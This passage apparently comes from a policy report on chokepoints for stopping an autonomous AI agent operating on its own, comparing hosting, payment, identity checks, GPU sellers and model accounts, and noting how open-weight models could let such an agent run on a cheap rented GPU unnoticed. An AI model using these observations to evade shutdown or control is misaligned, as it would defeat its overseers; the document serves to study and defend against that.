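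**Hosted-model accounts** come closest to passing all three tests of a chokepoint when the model is available only from its developer. Switching providers means using a different model, which may be less capable. The developer also has reasons to act, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. Closing one account does little if the model is open-weight.

| Control | Does an agent need the purchase? | How it does on the three tests | Compared with a human group | Evidence from agents |
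| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse desks | It needs a server that a host can suspend | Hosts respond mainly to threats to their own business | Harder to detect if it harms nobody, but suspension costs a large-model agent more | GitHub removed an agent's material after AISI reported it |
| Bulletproof hosts | Only if it attracts complaints | Many sellers of ordinary servers, but large GPU servers cost far more | Similar for a hosted agent, easier to stop for a large model | No known case |
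| Domain names | Usually not | Many sellers and cheap replacements | Harder to stop, since it may not need a name | No known case |
| Payment | Yes, unless it steals | Many ways to pay small sums, fewer for large regular ones | Similar for small bills, easier for large ones | Models handled cryptocurrency in AISI's tests |
| Identity checks | Yes, where sellers require them | Works only if most sellers ask for documents | Easier to stop | All seven models failed a simulated check in 2025 |
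| GPU sellers | Yes, if it runs its own model | Strong for large models, weak for small ones | Easier to stop with a large model; most human groups don't need GPUs | One unconfirmed claim of a purchase, at Alibaba |
| Hosted-model accounts | Yes, if it doesn't run its own model | Strong for a developer's private model, weak for an open-weight one | Easier to stop if the model is private | No known case of a provider cutting off an independent agent |

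The last two controls can weaken over time. AISI, citing outside data, puts open-weight models four to eight months behind the best private ones. An agent that needs a certain level of ability may therefore depend on one developer at first, but be able to get that ability from an open-weight model less than a year later. It would then need to rent GPUs or use one of the many companies that run open-weight models for customers. If smaller models later reach the same level, the agent could run on a single GPU that rents for $0.27 an hour, and neither its bill nor its choice of seller would make it stand out.
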